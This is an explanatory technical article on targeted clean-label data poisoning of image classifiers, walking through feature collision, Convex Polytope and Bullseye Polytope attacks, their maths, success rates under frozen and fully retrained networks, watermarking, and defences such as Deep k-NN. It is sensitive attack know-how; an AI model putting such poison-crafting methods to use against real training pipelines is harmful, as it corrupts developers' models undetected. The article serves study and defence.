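# Feature-space data poisoning when the victim retrains the whole network, and crafting poisons across several layers

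## Clean-label poisoning and two ways to reuse a trained network

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Developers of image classifiers run this risk because they often collect pictures from the web with automatic tools and little checking. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) that an attacker may only need to post a picture and wait for such a tool to collect it.

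The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants and controls. An availability attack degrades the model on all inputs, and routine accuracy monitoring usually catches it. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls some training examples but not their labels, which someone else supplies.

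Feature-space poisoning is both targeted and clean-label. The attacker leaves the image they want misclassified unchanged, whereas backdoor poisoning also requires adding a trigger pattern to the image at test time. Feature-space poisoning therefore suits situations where nobody can tamper with the input, and Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk. The attack is hard to build because the attacker does not control the labels. An attacker who did could simply add the chosen image to the training set under the wrong label, and a model that fits its training data closely would repeat the error.

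### The network in two parts

A neural network for image classification passes an image's pixels through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. All the layers before the last one form the feature extractor, written φ. For an image x, it produces the feature vector φ(x), whose length depends on the network's design. In InceptionV3, one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the vector has 2,048 numbers. The space of all such vectors is the feature space.

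The last layer is a linear classifier. It computes one score per class,

scores = W φ(x) + b,

where W has a row of weights for each class and b is a list of constants, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Because this step is linear, the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space, and two images with nearly equal feature vectors get nearly equal scores however different they look to a person. The extractor φ is far from linear. A slight change to the pixels, if somebody chooses it well, can move the feature vector a long way. Feature-space poisoning depends on both facts.

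### One frog and five ships

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks one photograph of a frog, called the target, and wants the victim's network to classify it as a ship. The target never enters the training data, and the attacker never alters it.

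The attacker then takes five ordinary ship photographs, called the base images, and changes their pixels slightly so that their feature vectors land on or around the frog's. The altered images are the poisons. A person looking at them still sees ships and correctly labels them as ships. The poisons make up 1% of the victim's training set, which has 500 images, 50 from each class. The attack succeeds if the network trained on that set classifies the unaltered frog image as a ship. Zhu and colleagues repeated this for 50 different frogs, one at a time, always starting from the same five ships. The success rate is the share of frogs classified as ships.

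To keep the poisons looking like ships, no pixel value may differ from the base image by more than ε = 0.1, or ‖x_p − x_b‖∞ ≤ ε, where x_p is the poison and x_b its base image. On the usual scale from 0 to 255 that is 25.5 steps, which is not small. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, show an extremely noisy airplane among the poisons they made under this limit, and their own benchmark allows only 8 steps. The main method of Shafahi and colleagues has no hard limit, only a penalty that grows with the distance from the base image (a supplementary version caps the change at 2 steps). When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the penalty version, it made one photograph of a cat unrecognisable. So "clean-label" describes who controls the labels and does not guarantee that every poison would get past a careful reviewer.

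The attack barely changes the network's overall accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose it. In the same frog-and-ship case, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured a test accuracy of 91.92% with three poisons in the training set and 91.60% with ten in *Bullseye Polytope*. In an experiment with dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues saw accuracy drop by 0.2% on average from 99.5%.

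The original papers use "target class" differently. Zhu and colleagues mean the class the attacker wants the network to assign to the frog, which is ship, while Shafahi and colleagues mean the class the target image really belongs to. The frogs also have a different role in *Poison Frogs!*, where they are mostly base images and the target image is an airplane.

### Three training regimes

Training a large network is expensive, so developers often take one already trained on a big data set and adapt it to their own task. This is called transfer learning, and it has two forms. In linear transfer learning, the developer freezes the feature extractor, runs the new images through it and trains only a linear classifier on the resulting feature vectors. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the developer starts from the pretrained weights and updates every layer of both the extractor and the classifier.

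| Regime | Feature extractor starts from | Classifier starts from | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transfer learning | pretrained weights | random or pretrained weights | classifier only |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | pretrained weights | pretrained weights, or random ones if the classes are new | all |
| Training from scratch | random weights | random weights | all |

φ₀ denotes the extractor before the victim trains on the poisoned data, and φ₁ denotes the extractor afterwards. Under linear transfer learning, φ₁(x) = φ₀(x) for every image x. Under end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also trains the extractor, so φ₁ depends partly on the poisons.

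Fine-tuning usually changes the weights in small steps. Zhu and colleagues set the learning rate, which scales each weight update, to 0.1 when they trained the classifier alone and to 0.0001 when they trained the whole network. In both cases they chose settings that would make the network overfit the 500 images. The attack depends on this overfitting, because a classifier that did not learn to label the five poisons as ships would be unlikely to label the frog as a ship.

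The names of these regimes are confusing. Shafahi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both use "transfer learning" for the frozen case only, and "end-to-end training" for fine-tuning from pretrained weights, although the phrase suggests training from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues use the clearer terms "linear transfer learning" and "end-to-end transfer learning". NIST describes the attack of Shafahi and colleagues as one on "fine-tuning and end-to-end learning", where "fine-tuning" covers the case in which only the last layer changes. Outside security research, the frozen case is now commonly called linear probing, and "end-to-end training" can mean training from random weights, as it does in *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025), a robotics study that compares all three regimes. Readers therefore need to check which weights were frozen in each paper and how the others were initialized.

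Schwarzschild and colleagues question whether the early experiments count as transfer learning, because they say the pretraining and fine-tuning data overlap. The objection applies to the end-to-end experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, which used the whole CIFAR-10 training set for both stages, so that in effect the attacker tampered with the data only for the last few rounds of training. It applies less well to the frog-and-ship case, which Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticize. Zhu and colleagues describe pretraining on 48,000 images and fine-tuning on others from the remaining 2,000. The images differ, but they come from the same source and the same ten classes, so the attacker's job is still easier than it would be if the victim reused the network for a new task.

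### What the attacker knows

To place a poison in feature space, the attacker needs a network to compute feature vectors. A white-box attacker has the victim's pretrained weights and can compute φ₀(x) for any image x. This is plausible because many developers build on the same few public networks. A gray-box attacker knows only the architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the layers. A black-box attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture. In Zhu and colleagues' work, the attacker also cannot send test images to the victim's model and observe its outputs.

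Without the victim's weights, the attacker trains substitute models and uses them to make the poisons. The attacker hopes that poisons which land in the right place in many substitutes at once will also do so in an unseen network. Zhu and colleagues used up to 18 substitutes, training six architectures at three dropout rates each. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and varying its rate made the substitutes more varied. The eight victim networks had different random starting weights from the substitutes. Six of them shared an architecture with a substitute, which made them gray-box cases. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, were black-box.

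The end-to-end fine-tuning experiments used a reduced set of 12 substitute networks from four architectures, so two of the former gray-box victims, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet, became black-box victims. "Black-box" in these results therefore means that the victim's architecture is not among the attacker's substitutes. The label does not indicate how well the victim protects its model, and averages over "black-box victims" from different experiments may cover different networks.

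The black-box attacker in these papers knows more than the name implies, because in most of the experiments the substitutes are trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested substitutes that shared no training images with the victim's extractor. Success fell to between 20% and 25% for both of the attacks they compared, even when the victim kept that extractor frozen.

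NIST and poisoning researchers define "white-box" differently. NIST's white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, while an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data counts as gray-box. The attacker in *Poison Frogs!* lacks only the training data, so the attack is gray-box under NIST's definitions, although poisoning researchers call it white-box.

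### A different network and a changed network

Poisons that work perfectly on the attacker's substitute network, with feature extractor ψ, can still fail on the victim for two separate reasons. The victim's extractor φ₀ may differ from ψ because it has a different architecture, starting weights or training data. The victim may also retrain its extractor, which changes φ₀ into φ₁.

More and better substitutes help with the gap between ψ and φ₀, which a white-box attacker does not face. But even a white-box attacker faces the gap between φ₀ and φ₁, because they know the initial weights but have to guess how training will change them. Aghakhani and colleagues note that retraining makes the outcome unpredictable "even in the white-box setting". With a frozen extractor, an unfamiliar network may place the poisons badly, but they will not move during training.

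Published success rates often combine the effects of switching to another network and retraining it. Aghakhani and colleagues define "transferability" as misclassification by the victim's model after fine-tuning, so in their end-to-end experiments a poison has to survive both. A low success rate alone is not enough to determine which one made the poison fail. The experiments of Shafahi and colleagues help separate the two effects because the attacker always has the exact pretrained weights, so a poor substitute network cannot explain a failure under fine-tuning. However, their frozen and fully retrained networks differ in architecture and data, which makes the comparison between the two regimes imperfect.

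### Frozen and fine-tuned networks today

Both ways of reusing a network are used today. Large general-purpose vision models have strengthened the case for freezing. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art object detection and image segmentation with a frozen extractor, and points out that one pass through a frozen network can serve several tasks, which saves considerable computation on small devices. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) applies a smaller, frozen version of the model to brain scans and trains only small task-specific parts on top. However, fewer deployed systems probably work this way than the number of papers with linear-probing results suggests. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes linear probing as a common diagnostic of feature quality, and adds that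 specialised work such as fine-grained tumour segmentation often needs partial or full fine-tuning.

The choice between freezing a network and fine-tuning it often depends on the computing power available. *CGEarthEye* (2025) kept its satellite-image model frozen in its main tests for lack of computing power, yet full fine-tuning was more accurate on all three of its classification sets, by more than 2% for the largest model on the hardest set and by less than 0.8% on the others. *Now We Know?* (2026), another comparison on satellite data, found that fine-tuning sometimes made the features worse when the model divided its images into coarse patches, but that a frozen model with a linear output layer did little better than chance on sea-ice maps.

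Many developers now choose something in between, such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights but inserts small trainable matrices into some of the layers. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis* (2025) tests it beside linear probing. LoRA takes far less memory and computation than updating every weight. The inserted matrices still change the feature vectors that reach the classifier, so φ₁ is no longer φ₀, and a security assessor should not treat such a system as linear transfer learning just because its documentation mentions frozen weights.

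## Why feature-space poisons work when the feature extractor is frozen

When the victim freezes the extractor, training moves only the classifier's flat boundaries. The attacker therefore has to place one or more points labelled "ship" so that any boundary that puts them on the ship side also puts the target frog there. Shafahi and colleagues did this with a single poison placed very close to the target in feature space. Later attacks spread several poisons around the target.

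### Placing one poison on the target

A feature collision is a poison whose feature vector nearly equals the target's. To make one, Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image x_b and look for the image x that minimises a sum of two terms:

x_p = argmin_x ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

Here x_t is the target. The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space, and it is zero when the classifier receives the same numbers for both images. The second term is the squared distance in pixels between the poison and the base image. It keeps the poison looking like a ship, so that a person will label it as one. A larger value of the constant β keeps the poison closer to the base image but makes its features match the target's less exactly.

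A classifier trained only on clean data would classify the poison as a frog because its features are those of a frog. But the poison is labeled "ship", so training moves the decision boundary until the poison lies on the ship side. The target has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on the ship side too.

How close the poison must be to the target depends on how far the poison is from the boundary between ship and frog. Let g(z) be the ship score minus the frog score at a point z in feature space, so g is zero at the boundary. Because g is linear, moving from the poison to the target can lower it by at most ‖w_ship − w_frog‖ times the distance between them, where w_ship and w_frog are the classifier's weights for the two classes. Ship therefore still scores higher than frog at the target if the poison is closer to the target than to the boundary.

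### One poison among 1,800 dogs and fish

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV3 with pictures of dogs and fish from ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last and trained a new classifier on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poison. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times, using a different test image as the target each time. The attack always succeeded, and the network assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. On the same network and data, an earlier method by Koh and Liang (2017) had succeeded 57% of the time using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction.

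The single poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees from that of a classifier trained only on the clean images. Most of this rotation happened during the first pass through the training data. Shafahi and colleagues infer from this that the attack may work even when the victim chooses poor training settings.

They also warn that 100% success is not possible in general. The classifier had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples. With more weights than examples and no duplicate images, some set of weights fits every label, so the classifier was certain to fit the poison (strictly speaking, the feature vectors also have to be linearly independent).

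The small distance between target and poison also helps explain the result. The number of weights is not a full explanation, because a classifier with 2,048 weights could also have fitted the target's true label if the target had been in the training set. Shafahi and colleagues stopped adjusting a poison once it came within 3 units of the target in feature space, or after a maximum number of steps. They based the threshold on the smallest distance between any two training images. A classifier needs large weights to make confident, opposite predictions at two points that close together, and no training example led it to learn such weights.

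In a follow-up, they added 900 cat images as a third class and attacked 100 randomly chosen targets, and every attack again succeeded. They argue that extra classes can help the attacker, because each one adds another 2,048 weights. Counting weights is only a rough argument, since each image's correct class must now outscore two other classes instead of one. The measurements are more convincing, because the classifiers labeled every training image correctly across their experiments.

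### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues point out that a poison collides with the target only if every number in its feature vector matches the target's, which puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on one image. The optimisation often meets these constraints by adding parts of the target to the poison. When Zhu and colleagues made pictures of hooks collide with a picture of a fish across several networks at once, one poison showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish.

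They replaced the collision with a weaker condition on a group of poisons. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. For two points the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. Their proposition states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to a class also assigns the target to that class.
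2. The target's feature vector lies in the convex hull of the poisons' feature vectors.

An attacker needs the step from the second condition to the first. Suppose that

φ(x_t) = Σ_j c_j φ(x_p^(j)), with c_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j c_j = 1,

where x_p^(j) is the j-th of k poisons. Take any rival class and let g(z) = w·z + b be the ship score minus that rival's score, where w and b are now the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. Then

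g(φ(x_t)) = Σ_j c_j (w·φ(x_p^(j))) + b = Σ_j c_j g(φ(x_p^(j))).

The constant b can be moved inside the sum because the weights add up to 1, so the target's score is a weighted average of the poisons' scores. If two poisons score 0.4 and 1.0 and have equal weights, the target scores 0.7. An average of positive numbers is positive, so ship outscores the rival at the target too. The same holds for every other rival, so the classifier labels the target "ship".

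This argument holds even if the poisons are far from the target and from each other in feature space, as long as some weighted average of their feature vectors equals the target's.

If the target lies outside the hull, the attack can still succeed, but success is not guaranteed. Let u be the point of the hull nearest the target. The perpendicular bisector of the line from u to the target is a flat boundary with all the poisons on one side and the target on the other, so a classifier can fit every poison and still recognise the frog. The victim's training might not produce that classifier, which is why the attack can still work.

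### When the nearest poison is the weaker one

A two-dimensional example shows why distance to the target is a poor measure of a poison's strength. If the target is at (0, 0) and a single poison is at (0.5, 0), they are half a unit apart. The separating line with the widest margin runs midway between them, 0.25 from each point.

If the attacker instead uses two poisons, at (−3, 0.1) and (3, 0.1), each is about 3 units from the target, six times as far as the single poison. But the segment between them passes through (0, 0.1), which is 0.1 from the target, so the best separating line has a margin of only 0.05. The range of possible directions for the line shrinks even more, because a line that separates the target from the single poison can run in almost any direction, while one that separates it from the pair must stay within about 2 degrees of horizontal. If the attacker lowers both poisons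 by 0.1, the target lies on the segment and no line can separate them.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a linear classifier trained on points in a plane. In one drawing, the two poisons are the training points closest to the target, but the best boundary classifies the target correctly. In the other, the poisons lie on either side of the target and the attack works.

The hull of five poisons has at most four dimensions, whereas a feature vector may have 2,048, so the hull has no interior in feature space, although flat drawings show one. Almost any small error in the remaining dimensions takes the target off the hull, so in practice the attacker can only bring the target close to it. Zhu and colleagues allow for this. Suppose an error smaller than some distance ρ still leaves the target on the ship side. A collision attack then needs the target to be within ρ of one particular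 poison, while a hull attack only needs it to be within ρ of some point on the hull, which covers a larger region.

### Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope

The attack that Zhu and colleagues built on this proposition is called Convex Polytope. For one network and one layer, it chooses both the poisons and the weights c_j to minimise

‖φ(x_t) − Σ_j c_j φ(x_p^(j))‖² / ‖φ(x_t)‖²

subject to c_j ≥ 0, Σ_j c_j = 1 and ‖x_p^(j) − x_b^(j)‖∞ ≤ ε for every poison. The numerator is the squared distance from the target to a point in the poisons' hull. The denominator matters when the attacker uses several substitute models: it stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each substitute has its own set of weights, so the target can lie in a different part of the hull in each network. Attackers can also apply the condition at several layers, which a later section explains.

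Once the target is in the hull, the objective is zero and the optimisation stops moving it further in. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the target therefore tends to end up near the edge. The weights also became uneven almost from the start, because the search for the best weights gives more weight to poisons that already lie near the target. The average entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, settled at about 1.70 bits. Five equal weights would give 2.32 bits, and three would give roughly the observed value, so some of the five poisons contributed little.

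In their own attack, Bullseye Polytope, Aghakhani and colleagues set every weight to 1/k and adjust only the images. It minimises

‖φ(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ(x_p^(j))‖² / ‖φ(x_t)‖²

under the same pixel limit. This also removes the slow search for weights. The objective now reaches zero only when the mean of the poisons lands on the target. Suppose that features are single numbers, the target is at 10 and two poisons are at 9 and 13. Convex Polytope has nothing left to improve, since weights of 3/4 and 1/4 already give 10. The mean is 11, so Bullseye Polytope keeps moving the poisons until they are centred on the target, for instance at 8 and 12.

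To test whether centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues ran nine other versions of the attack with fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even, especially against black-box victims. Fixing the weights alone does not explain this pattern, since the weights were fixed in every version.

Placing the mean on the target may sound like colliding every poison with it, and Zhu and colleagues did describe their multi-poison version of feature collision as Convex Polytope with equal weights. Aghakhani and colleagues correct this. Write v_j for the feature vector of poison j, v̄ for the mean of these vectors and t for the target's feature vector. Then

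(1/k) Σ_j ‖v_j − t‖² = ‖v̄ − t‖² + (1/k) Σ_j ‖v_j − v̄‖².

Feature collision minimises the average squared distance between the poisons and the target. Bullseye Polytope minimises only the squared distance between the poisons' mean and the target, up to scaling, and ignores how far the poisons spread around that mean. With poisons at 8 and 12 and the target at 10, the Bullseye objective is zero, while the average squared distance that feature collision would reduce is 4. Because the poisons can spread out, each stays closer to its own base image, and the optimisation doesn't have to make it look as much like the target.

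Aghakhani and colleagues explain that centring helps because a target in the middle of the hull is farther from its edge, and so less likely to fall outside when another network shifts the features. This can help only within the few dimensions that the poisons span. The averaging formula suggests that centring also makes the attack less dependent on any one poison. Suppose four poisons score +1 against frog and the classifier fails to fit the fifth, which scores −1. With equal weights, the target scores 0.6 and the attack still works. If the fifth poison had a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the target would score −0.2 and still be classified as a frog.

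Aghakhani and colleagues also give a more theoretical reason for using the mean. The order of the training images does not matter, so the trained classifier's output depends on the poisons only as a set, and by a known theorem, any function of a set can be written in terms of an average over its members. They concede that this is not a proof, because the theorem may require a feature map other than the network's φ.

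### Results against frozen extractors

In the frog-and-ship experiment with 18 substitute models, feature collision succeeded on at most half of the frogs for each of the eight victim networks. Convex Polytope succeeded on close to half or more for most of the networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the two attacks originally restricted pixel changes in different ways.

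Aghakhani and colleagues compared the two polytope attacks in the same frog-and-ship setting. After 800 optimisation steps with five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time and Convex Polytope 37.25%. A version of Bullseye that averages features over several random dropout settings reached 47.25%. Its success fell to 40.83% across all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, so frogs and ships are a somewhat favourable choice for the attacker.

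Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested all three attacks under the same rules. They pretrained the extractors on data that did not overlap with the victim's, chose targets and classes at random, and limited changes to each pixel to 8 steps out of 255. The attacker controlled 25 of 2,500 training images in the CIFAR-10 test and 250 images in the test on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The attacker made the poisons using a single network.

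| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

The first two CIFAR-10 white-box figures are uncertain because Schwarzschild and colleagues list them as 16% and 24% in an appendix, but Bullseye's lead is too large for the difference to matter. Freezing the extractor does not by itself make poisoning reliable. In the black-box columns, all three attacks mostly failed on an unfamiliar extractor when the attacker had only one substitute.

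Convex Polytope's white-box results are surprisingly low. Feature collision did better on TinyImageNet, even though enclosing the target in a convex hull of poisons is easier than making poisons collide with it. Feature collision also overtook Convex Polytope on CIFAR-10, by 93% to 49%, when the attacker had 250 poisons, which is the number of training images in a class. Uneven weights may be responsible, because Convex Polytope can satisfy its objective with a few poisons and give the rest almost no weight.

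The attack's success also depends on how the victim's extractor was pretrained. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original Convex Polytope setting with a known, frozen ResNet-18, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. When they pretrained the extractor with random crops and flips and a more common optimiser, success dropped to 12% in their detailed results (19% in the main text). Tightening the pixel limit from 25.5 to 8 steps only reduced success to 80%.

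All of these figures are for one exact image. Mirroring the frog photograph changes its feature vector, and in the same test this cut Convex Polytope's success from 88% to 40%. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to cover such variation by centring the poisons on the average features of several photographs of one car. Using five photographs instead of one raised success on unseen angles by over 16 percentage points, to 49.56%.

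Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope are still standard tests. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, uses them as two of its three clean-label attacks.

### What the guarantee requires

The convex-hull proposition assumes that the features stay as they were when the attacker placed the poisons, that the classifier is linear, and that it assigns every poison to its labeled class.

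A white-box attacker can rely on the features staying in place only if the victim keeps the extractor frozen.

The linearity condition is easy to overlook, because a developer can freeze the extractor and still train several layers on top of it. In the earlier example, with the target at 10 and poisons at 8 and 12, a nonlinear classifier could have a ship score minus frog score of |z − 10| − 1. This difference is +1 for both poisons and −1 for the target, so the classifier labels the poisons as ships and the target as a frog, even though the target is at the midpoint of the poisons' hull. The attack may still work against such a system, but the proposition no longer guarantees it.

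The third premise depends on the victim's training. Zhu and colleagues assume a "rational victim" who overfits the training set, since accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training error has levelled off. Aghakhani and colleagues checked how often victims really fitted the poisons. Their figures are averages over the eight victim networks in the frog-and-ship setting, with a frozen extractor and 800 optimisation steps:

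| Number of poisons | Poisons the victim classified as ships | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.33% | 28.00% |
| 5 | 84.45% | 42.50% |
| 7 | 86.57% | 49.50% |
| 10 | 88.98% | 57.75% |

With five poisons, the victims misclassified roughly one poison in six, despite training settings meant to produce overfitting. Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failed attacks to clean frogs in the training set that lay close to the target. These frogs kept the target classified as a frog, and in most cases they also caused a few of the poisons to be classified as frogs. Adding more poisons helped because they outnumbered the nearby frogs. It did not generally improve the placement of the hull, since the Bullseye objective fell little or not at all.

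An attack can fail even when the victim's classifier fits the poisons. When Aghakhani and colleagues limited pixel changes to 0.01, victims classified 96.05% of the poisons as ships, but only 4.5% of the attacks succeeded. Such poisons are easy to fit because their features stay close to those of the other ships. A poison close to the target is also among the clean frogs, which makes it harder to fit. The test used gray-box and black-box victims, so some attacks also failed because the poisons did not surround the target in the victim's feature space.

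A defence called Deep k-NN uses this neighbourhood by deleting any training image whose label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues found that setting k = 10 reduced the success rate of attacks with five Bullseye poisons from 42.5% to zero. The defence deleted about 26 of the 500 training images, about five of them poisons. It was much less effective when the target belonged to none of the victim's classes. With flower photographs as targets, 66% of attacks still succeeded at k = 50, because no cluster of clean images surrounded the poisons.

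The size of the training set may also affect fitting. In separate trials, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the data set. Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. A linear classifier with a fixed number of weights has more trouble fitting every label in a larger set, although optimising 500 poisons together may also have been harder.

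Success also varies with the target image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained clean classifiers 100 times and scored each test image by how confidently the classifiers recognised it over the course of training. They then took the images that every clean classifier got right at the end of training and attacked the 50 with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, using feature collision and Bullseye Polytope on a frozen ResNet-18. Both attacks succeeded much less often on the high-scoring images, so an average over random targets overstates the risk to those images and understates the risk to low-scoring ones.

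## What happens to a poison when every layer is retrained

When the victim retrains every layer, training can fit a poison in two ways. It can rotate the classifier's boundary, which is the only option with a frozen extractor, or it can change the extractor so that the poison's feature vector moves back among those of the images that share its label. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues found that attacks using a single poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials against a frozen network, but failed against a much smaller network when they retrained all of it.

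### One poison in a small AlexNet

The victim was a scaled-down AlexNet, an older type of image classifier. It had two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and three fully connected layers, the last of which was the classification layer. Its feature vector had 192 numbers. Shafahi and colleagues chose a small network because their measurements required hundreds of complete retraining runs.

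The experiment started with a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes through the data. This network classified every training image correctly, but only 74.5% of the test images. The victim started from its weights, added the poison to the training set and trained all the layers for 10 more passes at a learning rate of 0.0000185. The target was a photograph of an airplane and the base image was a frog. The attacker knew the starting weights and ran the feature-collision optimisation for 12,000 steps, compared with at most 1,000 when the feature layers were frozen.

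To see what retraining did, Shafahi and colleagues projected the feature vectors onto a plane. One axis ran between the average feature vectors for airplanes and frogs, and the plane also contained the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The projection therefore preserves each point's distance from the boundary, but points that look close together may be far apart in the other 190 dimensions.

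Before retraining, the poison and the target overlapped in feature space, among the airplanes. After retraining, the poison was among the frogs, while the target was still among the airplanes and the decision boundary had barely moved.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the network's early layers. A slight change to the pixels can make those layers produce airplane features for a picture of a frog, and the attacker's optimisation finds such a change. Because the poison is labelled "frog", the network makes an error on it, and training reduces that error by correcting the flaw. The attacker adjusts the image to bring φ(x_p) close to φ(x_t), but the victim's training then adjusts φ to lower the loss, which moves the two feature vectors apart.

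The drawing supports only part of this explanation. The poison moved but the boundary did not, so something before the last layer must have changed. This could be the convolutional filters, as Shafahi and colleagues suggest, or one of the two fully connected layers after them. Retraining the network with only the convolutional layers frozen would help settle which it was.

### A two-coordinate example

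Suppose an image consists of two numbers, (s, r), and the extractor computes a single feature, 10s + r. The classifier labels the image "airplane" if the feature is positive and "frog" if it is negative. The number r represents the real difference between the classes, and is positive for airplanes and negative for frogs. The number s represents a faint, meaningless pixel pattern that has far too much influence on the feature.

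The target airplane is (0, 1), so its feature is 1. The attacker starts from a frog at (0, −1), whose feature is −1, and adds 0.2 of the faint pattern. This produces the poison (0.2, −1), whose feature is 2 − 1 = 1. A person still sees a frog, but the classifier receives 1 for both images. If the extractor stays frozen, any classifier that uses this feature must give both images the same label.

Now let the victim train the extractor's weights, which are (10, 1). To lower the poison's score, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the poison's own coordinates from the weights, because each coordinate is the rate at which the score changes with its weight. A step of size 2 gives

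(10, 1) − 2 × (0.2, −1) = (9.6, 3).

The poison's score is now 9.6 × 0.2 − 3 = −1.08, so the network classifies it as a frog. The target's score has risen to 3, so the network classifies it as an airplane by a wider margin than before the attack.

The attacker relied on s, but training made most of the correction through r, which really separates frogs from airplanes. The weight on r tripled, while the weight on s fell by only 4%. Training could therefore outweigh the flaw without removing it.

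A step of size η changes the target's score by −η(x_p · x_t), where x_p · x_t is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so the step that lowered the poison's score raised the target's by 2. The attacker needs the sum to be positive so that the same step lowers both scores. In a deep network, the formula holds approximately for small steps, with x_p and x_t replaced by the gradients of the two scores with respect to the weights.

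### Fifty frogs with a faint airplane

Shafahi and colleagues gave the poison and the target something in common that training could not easily remove. Before optimising a poison, they blended its base image with the target:

b ← γ x_t + (1 − γ) b,

where b is the base image and γ is the opacity of the target. At γ = 0.3, each pixel is 30% airplane and 70% frog. They call this watermarking.

Adding a third coordinate to the example shows how watermarking can help. Let this coordinate, d, measure a detail peculiar to the target photograph, such as the shape of a cloud, and suppose the extractor gives it no weight at first. The target is (0, 1, 3), the frog is (0, −1, 0), and the extractor's weights are (10, 1, 0). A 30% blend of the two images is (0, −0.4, 0.9), and adding 0.14 of the faint pattern raises its score to 1, the same as the target's. The poison's sum of products with the target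 is now −0.4 + 2.7 = 2.3, which is positive. The same training step of size 2 changes the weights to (9.72, 1.8, −1.8). The poison then scores −0.98 and the target −3.6, so the network classifies both as frogs. In effect, it has learned to treat the cloud as a sign of a frog. An ordinary airplane at (0, 1, 0) scores 1.8, so the network still classifies it correctly.

This only works if d, the strength of the detail, is above about 1.15. Below that, the sum would be negative and the target would again move away from the frogs. At 20% opacity, d would have to exceed about 1.73. The example is much simpler than a real network, but it matches Shafahi and colleagues' finding that fewer attacks succeeded when they lowered the opacity.

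Shafahi and colleagues also made each poison from a different base image. If all the poisons come from one frog, the network can separate them from the target using features of that particular frog. With 50 different frogs, it has to learn features that separate every poison from the target while keeping the target among the airplanes. They argue that a "moderately-sized network" cannot learn such features when the base images are diverse enough.

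To check that all the parts were necessary, they removed one at a time:

| Base images | 30% watermark | Feature-collision optimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | yes | yes | success |
| One, used for every poison | yes | yes | failure |
| Many | yes | no | failure |
| Many | no | yes | failure |

They compare the single-frog failure to adversarial training, a defence in which the developer trains a network on altered images with correct labels so it learns to resist such alterations. Many altered copies of one frog would have much the same effect.

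The table describes attacks on one airplane, which the clean network recognised with a probability of only about 70%. It shows that removing a part can make the attack fail, but not how often this happens. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) provides wider evidence about the watermark. It repeated the fine-tuning experiment with different numbers of poisons and found that feature collision failed without the watermark. The two papers have two authors in common, so the check was not fully independent.

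Suciu and colleagues (2018) poisoned fully trained convolutional networks without a watermark, as a reviewer of the paper by Shafahi and colleagues pointed out. Suciu's poisons filled at least 12.5% of every batch, the small group of images used for one weight update. With batches of 128 images, that is at least 16 poisons per update. By comparison, 50 poisons spread at random among 50,000 images average only about one per eight batches. The watermark may partly make up for this scarcity.

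### A moving target and a still boundary

In the successful attacks, the target's feature vector moved with the poisons to the frog side of the decision boundary, while the boundary itself rotated by less than a degree. When the feature extractor was frozen, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average and the target's feature vector did not move.

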